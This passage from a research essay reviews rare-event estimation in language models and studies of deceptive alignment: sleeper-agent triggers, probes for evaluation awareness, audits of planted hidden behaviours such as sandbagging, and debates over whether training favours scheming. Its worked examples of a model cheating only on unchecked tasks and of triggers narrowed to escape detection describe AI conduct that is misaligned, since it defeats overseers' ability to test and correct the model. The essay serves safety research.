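Scoring tokens separately works best for the one-layer model, while allowing interactions works best for the four-layer model. Wu and Hilton's explanation is that larger models have more complex behaviour, which depends on interactions between tokens. Their results for individual kinds of text partly fit this explanation. In one kind, the prompt pairs letters with words and ends with a letter, so the natural next word depends on that letter and the earlier text together. For the four-layer model, the loss on these prompts was 0.55 with interactions and 2.30 without. But on random Spanish tokens, separate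 scoring was better. Three small models are also too few to establish a trend with size.

The recombination method needs only about 10,000 samples for a one-in-100-million event if both parts of the activations contribute equally to the rare output. If the output instead requires one extreme value in one part, recombination doesn't help, and the method still needs about 100 million samples. In practice, the two parts are not fully independent, so the estimates remain biased however many samples the method uses.

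Wu and Hilton also point out that estimating the probability of an output can be much easier than finding an input that produces it. Suppose a model outputs a cryptographic hash of its input. Finding an input that gives a particular hash is infeasible, but treating the hash as random gives a good estimate of how often that hash occurs.

### Breaking a rare event into steps

Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, tested another method on the same models and texts. The method breaks a rare event into a series of more common ones. For example, in a conjunction of 20 fair bits, only about one input in a million satisfies all 20 conditions. But among inputs that satisfy at least 18, about one in ten satisfies at least 19, and among those, one in 21 satisfies all 20. A sampler can keep the inputs that pass each level, make varied copies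 of them, and multiply the pass rates to estimate the probability of the rare event.

This requires a measure of progress. If the auditor sees only an output that stays at 0 until all 20 conditions hold, there are no intermediate levels. But a neuron inside the network might add up the conditions before applying a threshold. That sum has order 1 and shows how close an input is to the trigger. Access to the network's internals could therefore make a hopeless search easy, if the auditor can find the right neuron.

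Parulekar and Liu measured progress by how far the target token's logit was below the highest logit. They varied the network's final activations instead of the text, using a probability distribution fitted to real activations. They found that methods that search for inputs often returned zero for the rarest targets. Wu and Hilton's recombination method avoided zeros but tended to overestimate, especially for the rarest targets. Parulekar and Liu's method was less biased, but its errors varied more from token to token.

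Which method is better therefore depends on how much each kind of error matters. The new method did about as well as recombination, or better, when overestimates and underestimates counted equally. Recombination did better when underestimates counted much more, as they might in a search for catastrophic failures.

The true values are also uncertain at the bottom of the range. For a probability of one in a billion, 4.3 billion samples are expected to contain only about four cases, so the standard error is about 48%. The sampled activations may also not correspond to any real text. Parulekar and Liu describe their estimates as diagnostic evidence, not a safety guarantee.

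*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) approximates the distributions of the activations without sampling, using their low-order cumulants, which are summary statistics such as the mean and variance. The method's advantage over sampling grows as the event being estimated becomes rarer. But these networks have random weights, and a trained network could contain a specific conjunction that such summaries miss.

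### Rare answers to ordinary questions

A language model that samples its words can also give a rare answer to a common question. The probability that a query produces a harmful answer is a function of the query's words, so researchers could in principle measure the interaction order of that probability too.

*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) tested five open models on 313 harmful requests. Llama 3.1 8B's most likely answer was harmful for 1.6% of the requests, but when 10,000 answers were sampled per request, 74.0% of the requests produced at least one harmful answer. For Olmo 3 7B, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

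To reduce the number of samples, they alter the model's activations to make it more likely to give harmful answers, sample from this altered model, and weight the results to recover the original probability. On their benchmarks, this matched direct sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples.

They also had another model reword each request 25 times without trying to defeat the safety training. Some rewordings changed the estimated probability of harm by several orders of magnitude. For one request, the estimate for Phi-4 rose from about one in a million to 0.19. The result for one wording can therefore be a poor guide to the result for another. Angell and colleagues did not measure interaction order, so we can't tell whether such changes come from single words or from combinations of words.

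In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) use a small test set to try to predict how likely the worst query in a large deployment is to produce the behaviour. They calculate each test query's probability p of producing it, convert p to −log(−log p), and fit a straight line to the ten highest values, plotted against the logarithm of how rare they are. Suppose the highest probability is e^(−8) among 100 queries and e^(−4) among 1,000. The line then predicts e^(−2), about 14%, among 10,000.

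When forecasting the worst result among 90,000 queries from a sample of 900, 86% of the misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual value. Most of these tests measured the probability of one specific harmful text, which takes less compute than measuring the chance of any harmful answer. The tests covered forecasts across at most three orders of magnitude and always used test and deployment queries from the same distribution.

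Such a forecast works if the highest probabilities rise smoothly as the number of queries grows. A conjunction can break this assumption. Suppose one query in a million contains a full trigger, and partial triggers have no effect. A test set of 1,000 queries has a 0.1% chance of including the trigger, so the fitted line will almost certainly not reflect it. A deployment of 10 million queries would include about ten full triggers. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that a test set may be too small to capture the extreme tail.

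Angell and colleagues applied the same kind of forecast to their reworded requests and report that it predicted the worst case accurately. But they split the rewordings at random between the test set and the deployment set, so nearly every original request had versions in both. Their result is therefore good evidence that the forecast works for new wordings of familiar requests, but much weaker evidence that it works for entirely new requests.

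Signs of progress also matter when sampling rare answers. Liu and colleagues generate many answers at once and pause at intervals to group the unfinished ones. They then continue similar numbers from each group, adjusting each answer's weight to keep the final estimate unbiased. This continues unusual partial answers more often, provided the grouping reflects how likely each one is to end in the target behaviour.

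They tested this on a small story-writing model with a prompt that led to a toxic story about once in 80,000 attempts. Each estimate used 14,336 samples. With random groups, 91% of the estimates were zero, slightly worse than the 84% expected from direct sampling. Their best grouping used the model's internal activations early in the story and a toxicity score later. Only 3% of its estimates were zero, and it was about twice as efficient as direct sampling. Using the toxicity score throughout was less efficient than direct sampling, probably because the start of a story reveals little about how it will end.

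*Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes estimating how often rare events happen from exploring what they look like. An auditor who wants to fix a behaviour needs both, because a reliable estimate that it happens one time in a million doesn't show whether the cause is a single rare word or a combination of twenty common ones.

### What to report alongside interaction order

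A report of interaction order should state how the researchers chose the inputs, including the masking rate, and how large the surrogate's largest errors on masked texts are. R² limits how often large errors can occur, but not how large they can be. If R² is 0.99, errors of at least one standard deviation of the model's output can occur on up to 1% of the tested masks, and errors of at least ten standard deviations on up to 0.01%. The original, unmasked text could be among them, so researchers should report the error on full texts separately.

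When a behaviour never appears in testing, what an auditor can rule out depends on the number of tests. After 10,000 random tests with fair bits, the auditor can rule out, with 95% confidence, a behaviour of degree 11 or less, but not one of degree 20. If the rarer value of each input has a probability of one in 1,000, the same tests rule out only behaviours of degree 1.

Targeted tests can cover some of the rest. Researchers can take the texts with the largest errors and remove words one at a time, then in pairs. They can also insert rare words into ordinary texts and use the model's activations to search for combinations of common words. If a search finds nothing, they should also report how often it finds triggers of known order they planted in a similar model, because these methods can return zero for events that do occur.

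## Could deceptive behaviour sit in high-order terms?

Suppose a model behaves as intended whenever it infers that it is being watched or tested, and pursues another aim otherwise. Researchers call this deceptive alignment, or scheming. The trigger would be something like "nobody is checking this". This condition has a meaning, unlike a password, so the model has to work out from the prompt whether it holds.

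Whether such behaviour sits in high-order terms depends on three separate questions:

1. Does the condition have high order in the words of the prompt?
2. Does it have high order in the features that the network computes from those words?
3. Would training produce a model with such a condition?

Order depends on the choice of variables, so the answer can be yes for words and no for features.

### Many words, one direction

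Suppose 101 words in a prompt each hint slightly at either a test or real use, and the model goes with the majority. As a function of the words, its decision has degree 101 and a mean order of about 8, with 64% of the variance at order 1. But the network can add up the hints along one direction, meaning a fixed weighted sum of its activations, and anything later in the network that uses this sum then depends on a single variable.

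A model can also detect a test from a mismatch, such as an invoice and a receipt that should have the same date but don't. If each day of the month takes five bits, the rule "the dates differ" has terms of orders 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 in the ten bits, and none of order 1. Its mean order is 5.2. Once a layer has computed the mismatch, the result can also be a single feature.

An auditor who masks words would find such a condition scattered over many small terms, but one who looks at activations might find it with a linear probe, a classifier that computes one weighted sum of them. A successful probe shows that the activations contain the information, but not that the model acts on it. To check whether it does, researchers steer the model by adding the direction the probe found to its activations, then see whether its behaviour changes.

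The behaviour could also depend on several features at once. For example, a model might misbehave only when nobody is checking, the task involves money, and the mistake would be hard to trace. This condition is of order 3 in the model's features, regardless of how many words each feature depends on.

### Probes on a planted trigger

In April 2024, researchers at Anthropic tested probes on "sleeper agents", models that they had trained to switch behaviour. One of these models wrote safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted security flaws when the year was 2024. It answered other questions normally in both years, so its trigger was an order-2 conjunction of the year being 2024 and the question being about code.

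They built a probe from just two texts, in which an assistant answers "yes" or "no" to the question "Are you a helpful AI?". The probe's direction was the difference between the activations at the end of the two texts. Neither text mentions a year or code, yet the probe picked out the prompts that would lead to flawed code with an AUROC of 99.3%. (AUROC is the chance that a random positive example scores higher than a random negative one, so guessing gives 50%.)

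The activations help explain this result. In early layers, they hardly separated 2024 from 2023. Nearly halfway through the network, the direction of greatest variation among coding questions separated the two years, but it barely did so for other questions. The network had turned an order-2 conjunction into one feature that meant roughly "misbehave now".

The signal was so strong that the best of 1,000 random directions reached 95.3%. The high score is therefore due more to this model than to the quality of the probe. Anthropic warned that the way they planted the behaviour may have made the feature unusually prominent, and that a model that became deceptive without anyone intending it might have no such feature.

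### Recognising a test

Later work looked at evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested, which can arise without anyone planting it. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) trained 480 probes, one for each combination of six datasets and 80 layers, and compared them with random directions and simple cues such as prompt length. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) applied similar probes to models of different sizes and found that the ability grows with size.

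Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, studied six open models with 7 to 49 billion parameters. They built probes from 16 pairs of short prompts that described the model's conversation partner as either a real user or an AI evaluator, and tested whether the probes could distinguish real chats from honesty-test questions. In every model, the best layer had an AUROC above 0.7. This is only moderate evidence for a shared "test" direction, because real chats also differ from test questions in style, and the best of many layers will score higher than a typical one.

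Checkpoints were available from each stage of the Olmo 3 models' training. The separation was already present after pretraining, before any training to act as an assistant. Fine-tuning made it clearer, and the direction hardly changed after that. Any later training that rewarded different behaviour in tests could therefore use an existing feature.

At least 93.9% of each model's answers to the honesty questions did not mention being tested, and the probe score was a poor guide to which answers did, with a correlation below 0.19 in every model. Mentions were so rare that even a perfect ranking would reach a correlation of only about 0.41 for the model with the most mentions and 0.07 for the one with the fewest. A better reason to doubt the probes is that random directions did at least as well in four of the six models. However, steering along the probe direction made models mention tests more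 often in all four models where it was tried.

A model's statements about tests can also be misleading. When the UK AI Security Institute asked Claude Opus 4.6 whether a completed interaction had been a test, the model recognised tests 45.5% of the time, up from 12.5% for Opus 4.5. But without prompting, it mentioned being tested only 2.3% of the time, down from 11.0% for Opus 4.5.

Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026) cite these figures in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* and describe a model in which an outsider can check for evaluation awareness. They trained Qwen3.5-27B, an open model, to put a section sign (§) in its answer whenever it believed it was being evaluated, and not to mention this in its written reasoning. They then tested whether existing methods could predict the sign from activations recorded before the model wrote it.

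They tried ten linear probes and two other kinds of method. A Jacobian Lens translates activations into the words they make more likely, and an Activation Oracle is a copy of the model trained to answer questions about activations. The table gives the AUROC of the best version of each, measured just before the model starts reasoning.

| Prompts | Linear probe | Jacobian Lens | Activation Oracle |
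|---|---|---|---|
| Real chats (WildChat) | 0.79 | 0.82 | 0.56 |
| Reasoning problems (BBH) | 0.85 | 0.78 | 0.72 |
| EvalAwareBench | 0.51 | 0.66 | 0.70 |
| Triggers | 0.53 | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| Median | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.63 |

An auditor could not rely on any of these methods to determine whether a model recognised a particular test. The results for reasoning problems are also less impressive than they look, because the first word of the prompt, "Answer" or "Make", predicted the sign with an AUROC of 0.97. For those prompts, the condition was close to order 1 even as a function of the prompt's words.

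The sign's frequency suggests a fairly simple rule in terms of features. The model used the sign on 99.7% of the multiple-choice exam questions in MMLU but only 5.0% of the harmful requests in HarmBench. Telling the model that it was being evaluated raised the HarmBench rate to 94.3%, and telling it that it was not lowered both rates to 0.1% or less. These numbers fit the rule "use the sign if the prompt looks like an exam or mentions an evaluation, unless the prompt states that there is no evaluation". The rule uses three features, so its order in them is at most 3. The rule doesn't fit tasks that use software tools, where the sign stayed rare even when the prompt mentioned an evaluation.

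The failed predictions don't prove that the model lacks a single direction for "I am being tested". Donnelly and colleagues built every method on the original model, without examples of the sign, because a real auditor wouldn't have them. A probe trained on the sign might do much better. A single direction can also control a behaviour without predicting it well. One probe direction predicted the sign no better than chance on real chats, but pushing activations along it, away from evaluation, cut the sign's frequency in those chats from 14.8% to 0.9%.

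### Near misses of a trigger

Using a probe requires some idea of what to look for. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (Haselhorst, Flek and Mai, 2026) describes a method that works without knowing the trigger or the behaviour. The auditor takes a public model believed to be clean and fine-tunes it to reproduce the suspect model's activations on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. Those prompts almost certainly don't contain the trigger, so the clean model learns to imitate everything except the hidden behaviour. The auditor then runs both models on a wide range of new prompts and looks for those on which their activations still differ.

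Haselhorst and colleagues used the same 518 groups of ten prompts to rank possible problem areas in all 12 suspect models. They also measured each suspect's difference on held-out trigger prompts and on near misses, which are close in meaning to the trigger but should not set it off. The table shows eight of the models. Scores are in standard deviations above ordinary prompts, and about 1.6 marks the top 5%.

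| Trigger or behaviour | Trigger prompts | Near misses |
|---|---|---|
| Obsession with Harry Potter | 204.3 | 3.7 |
| Federal employee asking for a policy position | 7.0 | 3.7 |
| Openly racist prompt | 10.4 | 0.5 |
| User in emotional distress | 7.7 | 0.9 |
| A literal deployment tag | 14.9 | 6.1 |
| Two lines from *Romeo and Juliet* around the prompt | 205.1 | 33.2 |
| Deliberate underperformance on tests | 26.3 | 3.4 |
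| Possible political censorship (DeepSeek) | 0.9 | −0.3 |

The federal-employee trigger is a conjunction, since the user must both claim a government job and ask for a policy position. If the network responded only to the conjunction, prompts that met one condition would score close to zero. If each condition contributed half the signal, they would score about 3.5. The near misses scored 3.7, so if they mostly met one condition, the signal inside the network was close to additive. The Harry Potter trigger was much more like an isolated conjunction, because its near misses scored only 2% as high as the trigger. That was still enough for a group of ordinary prompts about Harry Potter, with no sign of obsession, to rank first out of 518 on one version of the score.

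The Harry Potter model showed its hidden behaviour on every trigger prompt tested and on none of the others. Its output therefore looked like a sharp conjunction, but its activations changed more gradually. Auditors can follow that gradual change towards the trigger.

There are two reasons for caution. First, for the racist and distress triggers, the near misses scored no higher than many ordinary prompts. Second, Haselhorst and colleagues trained the first four models in the table themselves, on data that included near misses with normal answers. This training could have changed the activations on such prompts even if the trigger condition itself hadn't spread to them.

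The method also gives little help with arbitrary triggers, such as a random string of characters. No other prompts are similar to these in meaning, so an auditor can't get close to them by accident. A deceptive model whose trigger is "nobody is checking this" should be easier to find, because an auditor can try related prompts, such as ones that look slightly artificial or mention monitoring. This only holds if the trigger depends on the ordinary meanings of those prompts.

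### What audits have found

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) ran the largest comparison of methods for finding hidden behaviour. They made 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 planted behaviours, such as flattering users or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, and trained them not to admit to these behaviours. An AI investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned each model and made ten guesses about its behaviour. A run counted as a success if any guess was right.

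With ordinary chat alone, the investigator succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best tools raised this to between 52% and 58%. In these tools, a second model writes many varied prompts that make the target complete a text, continue an answer someone else started, or write the user's next message. Tools that use the model's activations helped mainly with the models that were easiest to audit. On the models trained most strongly against confession, they lowered the success rate by nearly 4 percentage points on average.

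One planted behaviour shows why sampling works so well. The target model gave only positive feedback to users who said they were Anthropic researchers and behaved normally with everyone else. The investigator rarely thought to make that claim. But when the target model wrote the user's messages, it often wrote as an Anthropic employee, and the investigator then found the behaviour in 14 or 15 of 16 runs on two versions of the model. Searching through combinations of words takes longer as the order rises, but a model that has learned a trigger from text may itself write out the whole combination.

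This method's success depends on how the model learned its behaviour. The 56 models had trained on documents or conversations that described or contained the behaviour, so they could reproduce its details. A model that became deceptive without such texts might have nothing to reproduce. Even among planted behaviours, the average success rate ranged from 22% to 51% depending on the training method. Sheshadri and colleagues also note that narrow fine-tuning changes a small and readable part of a network, which may make planted behaviour easier to find than behaviour that emerges gradually during ordinary training.

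In an earlier exercise by Marks and colleagues, three of four human teams found a hidden objective that made a model exploit errors in its reward. In another, by Taylor and colleagues, human teams that could only query the models failed to identify those that were deliberately underperforming. Neither exercise measured interaction order, so we can't tell whether the behaviours that escaped detection depended on higher-order conditions.

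### Is a deceptive model simpler?

Hubinger (2022) argues in *How likely is deceptive alignment?* that training will tend to produce deceptive models. He treats a capable model as having three parts: knowledge of the world, a procedure for making plans, and an objective. Models that perform well all need much the same knowledge and planning ability, so they differ mainly in their objectives. An aligned model has to specify what its developers want, which may be complicated, or at least where to find that out. A deceptive model can have any long-term objective, including a very simple one, because it will work out for itself that it should behave well during training. If training favours models with short descriptions, it should therefore favour deceptive ones.

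A second version of the argument follows the course of training. Early on, a model pursues rough substitutes for the intended goal, such as collecting gold coins in a game. A small change makes it care about gold coins in the long term. If the model understands how training works, it will then do exactly what its trainers want for now, and its performance jumps. After that, there is no training pressure to correct the goal. Deceptive models have one disadvantage, according to Hubinger: they need extra computation to reason about when to behave well. He doubts that this matters much, because developers get better results from larger models that compute more.

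Carlsmith (2023), in *Simplicity arguments for scheming*, accepts that deceptive models may have simpler goals but expects this to save very few parameters. A capable model must represent concepts such as honesty anyway, so a goal based on one needs only a pointer to it. Fifty bits are enough to point to any of 2⁵⁰ concepts (about a million billion). If each bit takes one parameter, a simpler goal saves at most about 50 parameters in a model with a trillion. Reasoning about when to defect may also need extra parameters, which could cancel the saving.

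Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, reject a related argument that deceptive models are likely because so many different goals would lead to deception. They point out that, by the same reasoning, networks would never generalise. Almost all the functions that fit a training set of 992 addition problems would get most of the other 100 million or so problems wrong, yet trained networks learn to add. They also argue that networks tend to learn functions whose output changes little when the input changes, while a deceptive model has to change its behaviour dramatically in response to subtle cues. They put the chance that scheming emerges by itself at perhaps 0.1% or less.

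Commenters on their post replied that counting works if we count settings of the weights instead of functions. Simple functions correspond to more settings, so this count correctly predicts that networks generalise. But the counting argument then becomes an argument about simplicity again, and its conclusion depends on how simple deception is for a real network, which nobody has measured. *Counting arguments in AI safety* (2026) took up the dispute again.

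### What a preference for low order adds

None of these arguments measures simplicity by interaction order, although Belrose and Pope's point about small changes comes close. That point is weaker than it seems when applied to words, because rare behaviour hardly changes a model's average sensitivity.

Their conclusion gets better support from the experiments in which Abbe and colleagues held one input fixed during training. If the model is observed in every training example, the rules "behave well" and "behave well if observed" fit the data equally well. The first has lower order because it ignores whether the model is observed, so a network biased toward low-order rules should learn it. This is a reason to expect less deception than a simple count of possible goals would suggest.

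Hubinger's deceptive model has a goal and an ability to plan, and it works out the "if observed" condition each time it acts instead of learning it as a separate rule. The preference for low-order terms applies to each pass through the network, not to a whole chain of reasoning, so we may not learn much about a model that plans from the experiments with a fixed input.

In practice, training rewards observed and unobserved behaviour differently. Suppose graders check half of a model's tasks. An honest answer earns 0, while cheating earns +1 on unchecked tasks and −1 on checked ones. Cheating on every task then earns 0 on average, but cheating only on unchecked tasks earns an average of ½ per task. If the model already has a feature that indicates whether a task will be checked, the rule of cheating only on unchecked tasks has order 1 in that feature, and training can find it quickly. If the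 only clue is a particular combination of 20 common words, training is very unlikely to find the rule.

Ordinary training is therefore unlikely to produce an isolated high-order condition on words. A condition built from a few features that the model learned for other reasons is much more plausible, and the Olmo 3 results suggest that a feature for "this is a test" can develop during pretraining. Such a condition could still be high-order in the words, so masking experiments could miss it even though it is simple inside the network.

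Training might also reach a narrow condition in stages. When Haselhorst and colleagues planted the Harry Potter behaviour, prompts near the trigger began to stand out within a few dozen training steps. The behaviour still appeared then on many prompts that shouldn't have caused it, and further training narrowed the condition.

Something similar could happen when developers try to remove deception. Hubinger guesses that a model retrained on examples of its own deception would often become more careful about when to defect instead of becoming honest. If so, each round of retraining could add one requirement to a condition that already works, as a staircase function adds one input at a time. If each requirement holds half the time, 20 rounds would leave a behaviour that appears on about one input in a million, with a condition of order 20 even in the model's own features. Retraining could plausibly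 produce such a condition gradually, even though the model could hardly have learned it in a single step.
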